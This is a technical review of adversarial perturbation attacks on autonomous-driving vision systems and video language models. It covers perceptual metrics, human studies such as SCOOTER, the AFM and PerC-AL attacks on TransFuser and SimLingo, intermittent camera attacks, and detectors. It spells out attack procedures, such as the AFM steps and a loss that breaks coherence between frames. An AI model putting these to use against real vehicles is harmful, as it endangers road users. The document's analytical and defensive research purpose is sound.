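Researchers usually score a video by averaging the scores of its frames, which ignores changes between frames. An attacker could brighten every odd frame by 4 levels and darken every even one by 4. Each frame would have a PSNR of 36.1 decibels and an SSIM above 0.999 on mid-grey surfaces, and no single frame would look unusual. But at 30 frames per second, the brightness would alternate 15 times a second with a contrast of nearly 7 per cent, and a viewer would almost certainly see flicker. Brightening every frame by 4 levels would give nearly the same scores without the flicker.

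The visibility of grain in motion is harder to predict. If the attacker computes new grain for every frame, a still image may overstate how visible it is, because the eye averages over several frames and some of the grain cancels. A still may understate the visibility of UniAda's fixed perturbation, which does not cancel and may be easier to notice in motion.

A score could also measure the change in the perturbation between frames, δₜ₊₁ − δₜ. It would be 8 levels for the alternating brightness and zero for the constant one. But it would also be zero for UniAda's fixed pattern, which a viewer might notice because it never moves. A better score would measure whether the perturbation moves with each surface from frame to frame, as real texture does.

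### An early case from driving

Wang, Cho and Yoon (2020), in *Deceiving Image-to-Image Translation Networks for Autonomous Driving with Adversarial Perturbations*, used LPIPS to judge how visible their adversarial changes were. They attacked networks that translate one kind of picture into another, such as a map of labelled regions into a realistic street scene. Developers can use these networks to generate scenes for training driving models. The maps and photographs came from Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes.

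One attack added the same noise pattern to every image. Another moved pixels by small distances, as stAdv does, and a third rotated, shifted or shrank the whole image. Wang and colleagues then ran a segmentation network on the generated scenes and measured how many pixels it labelled correctly. The table gives the results for moving pixels in the maps.

| Limit on pixel movement (the study's setting) | LPIPS, altered map against original | Pixels labelled correctly |
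|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 66% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 37% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 35% |
| 3 | 0.19 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.24 | 30% |

The smallest movement did most of the harm, which supports the paper's claim that these networks are fragile.

The claim about visibility is much weaker. Wang and colleagues call the images altered by the noise attack mostly imperceptible because their LPIPS is below 0.3, but they report no test with viewers. They also measured an average LPIPS of 0.32 between real photographs and scenes generated from clean maps, a difference people could hardly miss with the two side by side. In the chroma-shift experiments, stAdv images had an LPIPS of only 0.021, yet viewers still reported a distortion in about half of the stAdv pairs. This comparison is rough because LPIPS values depend on the network used to compute them and on the images, but the 0.3 threshold is more than ten times the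 stAdv value.

The networks are also trained on photographs. When Wang and colleagues moved pixels in those photographs, the LPIPS reached 0.39, above even their own threshold. The attack that shifted the whole image filled the gaps at the edges with black.

### Each method leads on its own measure

Which attack looks best can depend on the measure. In their supplement, Luo and colleagues compared SSAH with PerC-AL and with Carlini and Wagner's attack on ImageNet, adding a total colour distance to the measures in their main results. All three attacks succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time. Lower values are better in every column.

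| Attack | Main quantity it keeps small | L2 norm | Colour distance | Low-frequency change | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | L2 norm | 1.51 | 152.5 | 0.67 | 12.14 |
| PerC-AL | Colour distance | 4.35 | 90.6 | 1.59 | 11.56 |
| SSAH | Low-frequency change | 1.81 | 124.3 | 0.06 | 3.90 |

Each attack scores best on the measure it minimises. PerC-AL would therefore look best if a paper reported only colour distance, but it ranks last on the L2 norm and on low-frequency change.

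There is still a reasonable case for SSAH. It comes second on both of the measures that its rivals minimise, and it leads clearly on FID, which none of the three minimises directly. But FID does not compare individual pairs of images. The colour column should also be interpreted cautiously, because Rony and colleagues found errors in PerC-AL's published code. If Luo and colleagues used that code both to run PerC-AL and to measure colour distance, they scored the attack with the same faulty formula it minimises.

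DASH's high SSIM and IFAP's score for matching the image's spectrum raise the same doubt, that each method may do well because it optimises the measure used to judge it. Researchers could reduce this doubt by choosing, before the experiment, a measure that none of the competing methods optimises.

### A learned distance as the limit

A developer can also put a perceptual distance to work in defence. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, started from the problem that a model hardened against one kind of perturbation often remains vulnerable to others. They wanted to train against everything imperceptible at once, and used a distance like LPIPS to approximate that set. Their method, perceptual adversarial training, solves

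minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f_θ(x′), y), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

f_θ is the model with parameters θ, and d is the distance between the two images' network features:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Ordinary adversarial training has the same form with an Lp norm in place of d. The difficulty is that clipping pixel values no longer brings an image back within the limit, because the set of permitted images has no simple shape. One of their attacks instead maximises the loss minus a penalty for exceeding the limit:

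L(f(x′), y) − λ max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The features can come from a separate network or from the classifier in training.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the trained models on CIFAR-10 and on 100 classes of ImageNet. They used five kinds of attack that the models had not been trained against, including L2 and L∞ noise, small warps and recolouring. They counted a model as correct on an image only if it withstood all the attacks. By this standard, their model was more than twice as accurate as the next best model. This is an advance on training with a single norm, though a model with doubled accuracy can still be wrong on most attacked images.

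The defence trains only on changes within its distance limit, so it may not cover a large but natural change, such as repainting a car. Laidlaw and colleagues asked people about their attack images and found that the learned distance, LPIPS, agreed well with whether people could perceive the changes. The results of a later, larger study of different attacks were much less favourable to LPIPS.

### SCOOTER's tests with people

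In that study, SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues found that many papers on attacks without norm limits had skipped human tests, and that none of the rest had given statistically sound results. They tested three recolouring attacks and three that use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps.

Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and eventually received about £2.70 for 18 minutes. They had to use a desktop or laptop and declare that they spoke fluent English and had normal colour vision. They were instructed to set their screens to full brightness and switch off blue-light filters.

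Because people with poor colour vision may miss recolouring, participants then took a short test with five images of coloured dots, four with a hidden digit and one without. A single mistake ended the session. Between 10 and 21 people failed in each experiment, although all had declared normal colour vision. Many had only overlooked the option "I don't see a digit", so some were probably inattentive rather than colour-blind. In a second check, participants saw six pairs of photographs and had to pick out the edited one in at least five.

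Those who passed rated 106 images on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), seeing them one at a time and without the originals. Fifty were unaltered ImageNet photographs, 50 came from one attack, and six were attention checks, such as a badly corrupted picture or a written instruction to choose a certain answer. In all, 346 people completed the task and gave 34,600 ratings, not counting the attention checks. The reported numbers of people invited do not add up in four of the six experiments, but the ratings match the number who finished.

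Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, in which an attack passed only if the data showed that the average ratings of real and altered images were within 0.2 points of each other. This was a good choice because a small study can easily miss a difference, so finding no significant difference would not prove that the images look alike. The 0.2-point margin came from how much the average rating of unaltered photographs varied between random groups of 50 participants, so it reflects sampling noise more than any judgement about how much suspicion matters.

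| Attack | Participants | Success against the model | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 74 | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv (recolouring) | 61 | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 61 | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 50 | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 50 | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
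| ACA (diffusion) | 50 | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

Every attack failed the test. The smallest gap was more than five times the margin, so the margin's exact size hardly affects the result.

Diffusion models helped less than one might expect. The simple hue and saturation shift from 2018 beat DiffAttack and came close to ACA. DiffAttack often smoothed textures or garbled written text, which would make the attack easy to notice on a road sign. ACA's pictures only loosely resembled the originals. AdvPP was the hardest to spot, but it fooled the model on only 241 of 2,966 photographs.

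Participants also rated the real photographs lower with AdvPP and ACA, and took about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. When fakes are hard to spot, people apparently begin to doubt the real images too. The gap between the ratings of real and altered images is therefore more informative than the rating of the altered images alone.

A seventh experiment, with 50 more people, tested an attack that computes its changes on models other than the target and keeps them as small as possible. The attack had the smallest gap of all, 1.01, but it too failed the equivalence test, and it fooled the target on only 3.6 per cent of the photographs.

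The target model probably made all the attacks look worse. It was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against L∞ perturbations of 4/255, so the attacks had to make larger changes than they would need to fool a standard classifier. Fazlija and colleagues noticed that the changes were more prominent than in the original papers' sample images, and suggest that the adversarial training or a flattering choice of samples could explain this. Participants also knew that some images would be fakes, and had just practised finding them. SCOOTER therefore shows that alert viewers, who are harder to fool than unsuspecting ones, can spot these images without seeing the originals.

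### How well the scores predict the ratings

Fazlija and colleagues also used rank correlation to compare people's ratings of each attack's images with 15 measures that compare an image with its original, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. A correlation of 1 means a measure ranks the images in the same order as people do, and 0 means no relation. The best measure overall was TOPIQ, a learned score of image quality. It reached 0.46 for the hue and saturation shift but only 0.27 for DiffAttack, 0.10 for AdvPP and −0.06 for cAdv. SSIM did worst of the 15 measures for the hue and saturation shift, at 0.07.

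The measures fail to match the participants' ratings partly because they calculate how far an image is from its original, while the participants never saw the original and judged whether the image looked real. A convincingly repainted car, for example, looks real but is far from the original. Some attacks also had few ratings, with Natural Color Fool averaging fewer than two per image, and noisy ratings lower any correlation. But AdvPP had about ten ratings per image and its correlations were still close to zero, so noise cannot be the only cause.

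The Fréchet distance, the formula behind FID, performed even worse. With features from a newer network, it rated Natural Color Fool best at 147 and AdvPP worst at 1,865, almost the reverse of the human ranking. The difference in the number of images may explain much of this. Both sets were compared with the same 2,966 originals, but Natural Color Fool had about 2,700 successful images and AdvPP only 241. Even a random sample of 241 unaltered photographs would have shown some distance. Ranking attacks by FID may therefore mislead when their success rates differ.

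Fazlija and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to give the same ratings as a cheaper screen. Rating a full set of images would cost about $5, compared with about £215 for a study with people. The model gave negative ratings to between 89 and 95 per cent of the images from four attacks, but to only 61 per cent of those from ACA and 29 per cent of those from AdvPP. It was least reliable on two of the attacks that people also found hardest.

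### What a test on driving images would need

No published experiment seems to have tested whether viewers can find digital perturbations in driving frames under controlled conditions, though one may exist. SCOOTER used photographs of single objects, and user studies of altered road signs cover changes made to the scene before the camera captures it.

A sound test would first fix the display and viewing distance, and would also prevent zooming. SCOOTER left screen size, resolution and distance to the participants. These matter little for recolouring, since a car's colour looks much the same from anywhere in the room, but they could determine whether participants notice an attack in the finest frequency band.

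Viewer studies would also have to show participants the exact image that fools the model. If an online study sends its frames as compressed JPEGs or video, the compression may erase a fine perturbation, and participants would then judge an image that no longer fools the model.

A study's limit on viewing time should suit its claim of imperceptibility. A driver or safety operator may glance at a screen for half a second, while an engineer investigating a crash can study one frame for an hour. SCOOTER's participants took 6 to 8 seconds per image on average, and the chroma-shift study set no time limit.

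Whether viewers should see a reference image also depends on the claim. To test whether a frame is indistinguishable from the original, experimenters should show the original with two candidates, one altered and one not, and ask which candidate differs. Viewers who guess will be right 50 per cent of the time. To test whether a frame is inconspicuous, experimenters should show it alone to people who have not heard about attacks and ask an open question about what they noticed.

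Both tests should use moving clips at the camera's frame rate as well as stills, because flicker and fixed grain appear only in motion. The clips should include signs, sky and road in realistic proportions, and the experimenters should measure the attack's success on the same clips that people judge.

A test of imperceptibility also needs enough judgements. If viewers are right 55 per cent of the time, as the chroma-shift results imply, 100 judgements cannot distinguish them from people who are guessing, because they are only 5 percentage points above chance and the standard error is also 5 points. With 800 independent judgements, the standard error falls to 1.8 points. Repeated answers from one person are not fully independent, so the experimenters would need many viewers and many scenes.

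## Perceptual and norm-limited attacks compared on driving agents

In 2026, Zeng and colleagues ran several attacks on the same two driving agents, TransFuser and SimLingo, and scored them the same way. Without a viewer study on driving frames, this is the closest thing to a fair comparison. They used FGSM and PGD, the colour-based PerC-AL and Natural Color Fool (NCF), the diffusion attack DiffAttack, and their own method, Adversarial Flow Matching (AFM). PerC-AL ruined the images for one agent but changed them only faintly for the other, and NCF mostly failed.

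### How Adversarial Flow Matching works

AFM changes an image generator's internal representation of a frame instead of changing pixels directly. An encoder compresses the frame into this representation, a smaller array of numbers called the code, and a decoder turns a code back into a picture. A flow-matching network turns random noise into the code of a plausible image by predicting a velocity, meaning how far and in which direction the numbers should move. The network in AFM predicts the average velocity u over the whole path from noise to code, so it can generate the code in one step.

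The attack works as follows:

1. Encode the frame and run the network backwards to find z_mid, the noise that would generate it.
2. Add a change δ_z to the noise and a change δ_u to the velocity, and generate a new code:
   z_adv = (z_mid + δ_z) − (u(z_mid + δ_z) + δ_u)
3. Decode z_adv into a picture, and measure how far the features in the agent's Transformer have moved from those of the clean frame.
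4. Adjust δ_z and δ_u to move the features further, and repeat, 50 times in all.

No value of δ_z or δ_u may exceed 0.03. This limit applies to the code, so it does not fix how many levels a pixel may change. Because there is only one step, perturbing the velocity by δ_u just shifts the finished code.

The loss gives triple weight to the lower 45 per cent of the feature map, where the road usually is, and extra weight to the places the Transformer attends to most. A penalty keeps the standard deviation of the code close to its original value. The loss does not specify a direction for the car, so the attack disturbs the features without controlling which way the path bends.

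Encoding and decoding a frame usually loses some fine detail even without an attack. Zeng and colleagues report no scores for frames passed through the generator without a perturbation, so part of the visible difference they measured for AFM may come from the generator rather than the attack.

### What happened to the colour methods

The table gives results for TransFuser in common scenes and SimLingo in daylight. Success means that the predicted path was unsafe.

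| Attack | TransFuser, success | SSIM | LPIPS | SimLingo, success | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89.7% | 0.708 | 0.370 | 79.5% | 0.745 | 0.407 |
| PGD | 92.0% | 0.732 | 0.359 | 95.5% | 0.795 | 0.346 |
| DiffAttack | 60.1% | 0.871 | 0.165 | 60.0% | 0.939 | 0.110 |
| PerC-AL | 97.1% | 0.196 | 0.694 | 71.4% | 0.973 | 0.089 |
| NCF | 15.3% | 0.879 | 0.256 | 32.3% | 0.917 | 0.219 |
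| AFM | 88.2% | 0.881 | 0.141 | 87.1% | 0.961 | 0.074 |

PerC-AL had the highest success rate on TransFuser, reaching 99.3 per cent in complex scenes. But its images were plainly damaged, with an FID of 190 in complex scenes and 224 in common ones, while no other attack exceeded 65. By the SSIM formula, lowering the score to 0.2 takes random grain of about 16 levels on smooth sky and more than 110 levels on a hedge, which anyone would notice. On SimLingo, PerC-AL had the best SSIM of the six attacks and succeeded in about 70 per cent of cases.

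On TransFuser, NCF moved the predicted path by only 0.26 metres on average in complex scenes, where it succeeded 7.3 per cent of the time. PGD moved the path by 5.8 metres. One plausible reason for the gap is that a route depends mostly on where the road and the other vehicles are, and recolouring leaves every shape in place. Another is that TransFuser can also rely on its LiDAR. SimLingo has no LiDAR, and NCF did better there, with success rates of 32.3 per cent by day and 24.7 per cent by night.

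NCF and AFM have nearly the same SSIM on TransFuser, but participants in SCOOTER easily spotted NCF's images. An SSIM of 0.88 is therefore weak evidence that either attack is imperceptible.

### Why PerC-AL could behave so differently

Zeng and colleagues do not explain the contrast, so this explanation is inference. PerC-AL reduces colour difference only while the model is wrong. That is easy to check for a classifier, but a driving agent outputs a path, so someone has to decide how far the path must move before it counts as wrong. If that threshold is high, PerC-AL keeps taking steps that ignore colour, and nothing in the method stops the perturbation from growing. If it is low, the attack spends most of its time reducing colour difference and ends with a faint perturbation that may not move the path far enough to count as a success.

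The path shifts fit this explanation. PerC-AL moved TransFuser's path by about 6.8 metres and SimLingo's by 2.2.

The hand-tuned step lengths may also have been wrong for TransFuser, since a length that suits pixel values on one scale can be far too large on another. The transfer tests, described below, give this some support, because PerC-AL's images computed on TransFuser had an average SSIM of 0.776 there, not 0.2. The source agent was the same, so its architecture alone cannot explain the ruined images, and either the settings or the frames must have mattered. The errors that Rony and colleagues found in PerC-AL's published code could also have weakened the steps that remove colour, though that would presumably have affected both agents.

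Whatever the cause, a hard cap would have limited the damage to the image. Random grain of 8 levels cannot push SSIM below about 0.48, even on a perfectly flat surface. A colour objective combined with such a cap might have succeeded less often, but its success rate would have been evidence about hidden perturbations, unlike the 97 to 99 per cent on TransFuser.

### Is AFM the least visible?

AFM has the lowest LPIPS in the table and the lowest FID in all four kinds of scene. But in daylight on SimLingo, its SSIM is 0.961, below PerC-AL's 0.973. Zeng and colleagues' claim that AFM has the best visual quality on both agents is therefore wrong on one of the three measures.

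AFM is the least visible of six attacks, but it is not necessarily invisible. Its LPIPS ranges from 0.074 on SimLingo by day to 0.147 in TransFuser's complex scenes. As a rough comparison, this is three to seven times the LPIPS of the stAdv images, in which viewers often noticed a distortion. Zeng and colleagues did not use human observers.

The comparison with FGSM and PGD is harder to interpret because Zeng and colleagues do not report the norm limits they used. An attacker can make PGD fainter by lowering its limit. Random noise of 2 levels gives an SSIM of about 0.94 even on a featureless surface, which is better than AFM's score on TransFuser and close to its score on SimLingo. The collisions that Bouzidi and colleagues caused at 2 levels suggest that PGD might still bend the path at that limit.

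Zeng and colleagues varied the limit for AFM, their own method, and found that a larger limit raised success and lowered image quality. They tested each rival attack at only one setting, which they chose themselves. A fair comparison would vary the limit for every attack and compare success at equal visibility. They also tested no method that confines the change to frequency bands, although they discuss SSAH as related work.

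### From one agent to the other

To test transfer, Zeng and colleagues computed altered frames on one agent and gave them to the other.

| Attack | Success, SimLingo to TransFuser | Success, TransFuser to SimLingo |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8.4% | 47.2% |
| PGD | 8.4% | 50.7% |
| DiffAttack | 12.6% | 48.4% |
| PerC-AL | 3.4% | 45.8% |
| NCF | 8.6% | 45.0% |
| AFM | 12.8% | 46.7% |

Adversarial frames made on SimLingo had little effect on TransFuser. AFM had the largest effect, but its lead over DiffAttack was only 0.21 percentage points, or one frame in about 480.

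In the other direction, six very different attacks all succeeded 45 to 51 per cent of the time and moved the path by 1.2 to 1.3 metres. NCF did better here than when Zeng and colleagues aimed it at SimLingo directly (45.0 per cent against 32.3 by day), although an attack should not improve when it loses access to its target. Given this and how similar the results are, something other than the attack's design probably accounts for much of these rates. SimLingo may, for instance, react strongly to almost any change in frames that differ from its own training data. The test did not include frames with random noise of the same size, which would have settled the matter.

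These results do not support the claim that an attacker only needs to know that the target contains a Transformer. AFM succeeded in 69 to 88 per cent of cases when it used the Transformer's gradients, but without them it succeeded in 13 per cent on TransFuser and did no better than FGSM on SimLingo.

### In closed loop, a stationary car

Zeng and colleagues then ran SimLingo on ten routes from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark that runs in CARLA, and attacked one in every ten frames. Without an attack, the agent completed all ten routes with no recorded failures. The table gives the average number of collisions per route and counts a car as blocked if it stood still for too long.

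| Attack | Route completed | Off-road rate | Collisions | Routes blocked | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.3% | 15.0% | 2.7 | 70% | 0.511 |
| PGD | 23.1% | 16.3% | 2.4 | 70% | 0.555 |
| DiffAttack | 5.1% | 18.6% | 0.6 | 70% | 0.915 |
| PerC-AL | 10.6% | 26.1% | 1.4 | 50% | 0.922 |
| NCF | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 | 100% | 0.912 |
| AFM | 17.3% | 40.1% | 1.5 | 60% | 0.956 |

NCF is the most destructive attack by route completion alone, because the car never set off. It was blocked on all ten routes, hit nothing and never left the road. This is a failure of the driving system, and a car that froze in moving traffic could be dangerous, but staying at the starting point is much less serious than being steered off the road.

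The result is also strange because NCF succeeded on at most a third of SimLingo's daytime frames in the open-loop test, yet here altering one frame in ten kept the car permanently stationary. Zeng and colleagues call their schedule a "temporal persistence strategy" but also describe the attacks as intermittent. The car's failure to move would be easier to explain if each alteration stayed in place until the next one.

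Zeng and colleagues rightly warn against judging attacks by route completion. They distinguish attacks that freeze the car from AFM, which they say hijacks it, and AFM did have by far the highest off-road rate. NCF fits the freezing group, but DiffAttack, which they also put there, does not. DiffAttack left the car blocked on seven routes, the same number as FGSM and PGD, and had a higher off-road rate than either. AFM left the car blocked on six. With ten routes, one route is worth ten percentage points, so differences of this size mean little. FGSM's 2.7 collisions per route partly reflect the car getting further, since a car that stops early has fewer chances to hit anything.

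The simulator also pauses while the attacker computes. AFM took about 6.7 seconds per frame on a high-end graphics card. At 30 frames per second, ten frames last a third of a second, so the attack is about twenty times too slow to keep to this schedule on a moving car.

### Intermittent attacks on a single route

Zeng and colleagues were not alone in finding that an attacker need not alter every frame. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD2*, tested TransFuser and another CARLA agent, InterFuser, which has a safety controller that can override risky actions. They assumed an attacker who can neither query the agent nor see inside it, and simulated three attacks on the cameras:

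- blur, of the kind that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's image stabiliser;
- ghost objects, faint patterns meant to make detectors report things that are not there, with an L∞ limit of 4 or 8 levels;
- coloured strips, of the kind that electromagnetic interference can cause in the camera's circuits.

The table gives driving scores out of 100. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each offence. A single collision with another vehicle lowers the score by 40 per cent. Without an attack, TransFuser scored 100. InterFuser scored 74.2 because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. The simulation ran at 20 frames per second.

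| Attack | TransFuser, every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th | InterFuser, every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects, 4 levels | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Ghost objects, 8 levels | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Interference, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Interference, medium | 69.9 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 100.0 | 42.0 | 70.0 |
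| Interference, high | 0.3 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100.0 |

Both agents clearly drove worse as more frames were blurred, but the other rows are erratic. Ghost objects of 4 levels harmed TransFuser far more when they appeared in every fourth frame than in every frame, and InterFuser sometimes scored higher under interference than without any attack. Sahu and colleagues suggest that it matters whether a perturbation happens to fall on something important. That may be true, but all these scores come from one route of 1,130 metres, and they acknowledge that the simulator is partly random, so one chance collision is enough to produce many of the differences in the table.

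Under high interference in every frame, TransFuser covered 0.26 per cent of the route, about 3 metres, and incurred no penalties for offences. As with NCF, the score was very low because the car hardly moved.

The blur was the most reliable attack and also the most visible. Sahu and colleagues attribute its strength to its larger changes, which they say people notice more easily. The ghost objects stay within 4 or 8 levels, so they are the closest of the three attacks to a hidden perturbation, and their results are among the noisy ones.

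Altering only some frames also affects how noticeable the changes are. At 20 frames per second, an alteration to one frame in eleven appears about twice a second. Faint grain should be harder to see at that rate than when it covers every frame. But if NCF makes the colours of the whole scene warmer in one frame in ten, the video flashes. Neither study tested this with viewers.

### A detector that compares frames and cameras

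A computer in the car can also compare an altered frame with its neighbours. Sahu and colleagues' detector, AD², takes images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments. A small network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One Transformer module then checks for disagreement between the cameras, and another checks for abrupt changes between the two moments. The output is one of four labels: clean, blur, ghost objects or interference.

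AD² made no mistakes on 4,450 test samples from a route that was not in its training data. CyberDet, an earlier detector with about twenty times as many parameters, was right 98.1 per cent of the time. AD² took 0.16 milliseconds per sample, which would be fast enough for use in a car.

The perfect score on this test offers limited reassurance because the detector had trained on examples of the same three attacks. Sahu and colleagues also tried methods that model only clean images. These separated the blur well but could not tell the ghost objects from clean frames. The test therefore does not show whether AD² would detect an unfamiliar perturbation such as PerC-AL's or AFM's. They also did not test an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to evade it. They argue that this would be hard to do with sound or radio waves, but the argument does not apply to someone who edits the image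 file.

False alarms matter too, because the car must respond whenever the detector fires, for example by stopping safely. The test contained 1,780 clean samples. Even if they were all independent, finding no false alarms among them is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17 per cent, or some 120 false alarms an hour at 20 frames per second.

An intermittent attack creates abrupt changes that such a detector could detect. A constant pattern like UniAda's creates one only at the first altered frame, though comparing cameras might still reveal the pattern after that.

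### Breaking the link between frames

Some driving models take video as input and describe the scene in words. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) describes an attack on such models. The attack tries to destroy the coherence that a model relies on to follow events. It does not, as its name might suggest, keep the perturbation coherent from frame to frame.

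The attack has two stages, both computed on substitute models. It first picks the frames that best match a set of captions and alters only the areas where an object detector has found something, by up to 32 levels per value, to pull each image away from its captions. It then alters the areas where the detected objects have moved, by up to 16 levels, to make successive frames look unrelated. The quantity it lowers is

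L = (1 / (K − 1)) Σ mₜ · cos(E(x′ₜ), E(xₜ₊₁))

where K is the number of frames, E turns a frame into features, x′ₜ is the altered frame, xₜ₊₁ is the next one, and mₜ marks the moving areas.

Bin Jahlan and colleagues tested it on 800 videos from BDD100K, a collection of American driving footage, and on 85 nuScenes scenes. Video-LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL are general-purpose models, while Dolphins was adapted to driving.

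| Model | BDD100K, objects only | BDD100K, both stages | nuScenes, objects only | nuScenes, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 32.6% | 71.0% | 57.6% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 45.0% | 84.2% | 64.7% | 96.5% |
| Dolphins | 46.9% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 47.1% |

These percentages are not comparable with those for TransFuser and SimLingo, because the models here described videos instead of driving. An attack succeeded if the model's description of the altered video shared less than half of its words with its description of the original. "The car slows for a red light" and "The vehicle brakes because the signal is red" share two of their twelve different words, an overlap of 0.17, so that change would count as a success even though the meaning is the same. The experiment also lacks a control in which a model describes the same clean video twice, or a video with random noise. FGSM, computed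 on a substitute model, succeeded in 18 to 35 per cent of cases, so a fair share of the successes may not require a strong attack.

The second stage adds a large gain for the two general-purpose models, which suggests that changes between frames affect them. Bin Jahlan and colleagues think Dolphins resisted the attack because it specialises in driving. Dolphins may also describe most driving scenes in similar words, which would keep the overlap high however well it interpreted the scene.

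The claim that the changes are imperceptible rests on an average SSIM of 0.82 on BDD100K and 0.79 on nuScenes. Both scores are below AFM's lowest, and the limits of 32 and 16 levels are four times and twice the common 8. The averages also understate how much the detected objects change, because everything outside them stays untouched. If the objects covered a third of the frame, an overall SSIM of 0.82 would mean about 0.46 on the objects, which are the cars and pedestrians a viewer is most likely to watch.

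## Who would have to notice: altered frames and altered road objects

In the experiments on TransFuser and SimLingo, software passed the altered frames straight to the driving agent, and nobody looked at them. The same would usually happen if an attacker edited frames inside a real car, so their appearance would hardly matter unless a person or a program inspected them. An altered road sign is different because drivers, pedestrians and road crews all see it.

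### Who might look at a frame

Papers that call a perturbation imperceptible rarely specify who might be looking. The table lists likely observers and how they would work, but these are guesses, not documented practice.

| Observer | What they examine | Time available | What they can compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or passenger | A dashboard display | A glance | The road outside |
| Remote operator | Live video, usually compressed | Seconds | Other cameras |
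| Data labeller | Single frames, often enlarged | Seconds to minutes | Neighbouring frames |
| Crash investigator | Recorded frames at any size | Hours or days | Other recordings, the site itself |
| Software detector | Exact pixel values | Milliseconds | Other frames and cameras |

A dashboard often displays what the system has recognised instead of the camera image. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used these displays to test false signs on two production cars in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. An experimenter in the back seat watched the displays, which showed a speed limit of 5 km/h although no such sign existed. A driver on a fast road would know at once that something was wrong, even if the attacker had hidden the cause well.

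Video compression can erase a fine perturbation, so a remote operator may not see the change that was present in the driving model's input. The operator would then see the car behaving strangely on a road that looks ordinary.

The crash investigator is the hardest person to deceive, because they can enlarge every frame and rerun the model on the recording. If the recorder stored the altered frames, the model would probably repeat its error, and the investigator might blame an ordinary fault in the model. A nearly invisible perturbation is perhaps most useful in this situation. If the recorder copied the frames before the attacker changed them, the model would behave correctly on the recording, which would suggest tampering.

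Software may detect a perturbation too faint for people to see, because the perturbation can still have unusual statistics. Detectors such as AD² also check for disagreement across frames and cameras.

### Do attackers need invisible changes?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need images that nobody could tell from the originals. They found no compelling example. They distinguish five degrees of freedom an attacker might have:

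- **Indistinguishable perturbation.** The attacker must start from a given image and change it undetectably.
- **Content-preserving perturbation.** Any change is allowed if the content survives. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture to evade a copyright filter, and the viewers will not mind.
- **Non-suspicious input.** The attacker can submit anything that people would take for real, such as a disguise that gets a banned visitor past both a camera and a guard.
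- **Content-constrained input.** The input must carry something specific, like the advertisement in a spam email.
- **Unconstrained input.** Anything will do, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

Their driving example is the stop sign. An attacker who wants cars to miss one can cover it or knock it over, which requires no machine learning and works against every model. Signs also fall over in the wind, so designers already have to make cars cope with missing ones.

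The objection is at least as strong for frames altered inside the vehicle. Anyone who can rewrite the camera's images could probably also freeze or replace them, and might be able to interfere with the controls directly. Hiding the perturbation is therefore worthwhile only if someone will inspect the frames afterwards.

Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can help an attacker, because it may let them deny responsibility or use the attack for longer before anyone detects it. A fallen sign will probably be back up within days, while one with a grey smudge might stay in use for months. But this argument treats visibility as a matter of degree, so an attacker can still gain something from an inconspicuous change even if it is distinguishable from the original.

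The other reply, which does not depend on attackers, is that a small enough perturbation cannot change the correct answer, so researchers can score a model on millions of altered images without asking people to label them. Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, adds that research on small perturbations can reveal basic weaknesses in neural networks. Recolouring is less suitable for scoring without human labels because changing the colour of a traffic light or lane line can change the correct answer.

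Small perturbations are limited even as a test of robustness. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who introduced the norm-limited test meant it as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to others, but the best defences were mostly tuned to the test and did not generalise. Many also made more errors on ordinary images. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a hardened model was preferable to an ordinary one only if attackers were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time, which is more often than most car makers would expect.

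### What distance does to a faint pattern

A perturbation on a road sign has to survive printing, weather, changing light and the camera's limited resolution. Suppose a camera's image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers a horizontal angle of 60 degrees, which gives about 29 pixels per degree near the centre. A sign 75 cm wide and 30 metres away is then about 42 pixels across, so each pixel covers 1.8 cm of the sign. The camera blurs together any detail finer than that.

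The average observer in the resolution experiment described earlier could distinguish black and white detail at up to 94 pixels per degree, about three times as fine as this camera can record. A person with good eyesight could therefore see high-contrast detail on the sign that the camera would miss. Attacks on digital frames hide changes in patterns too fine for people to see well, but as a sign gets farther away, the camera stops resolving those patterns before people do.

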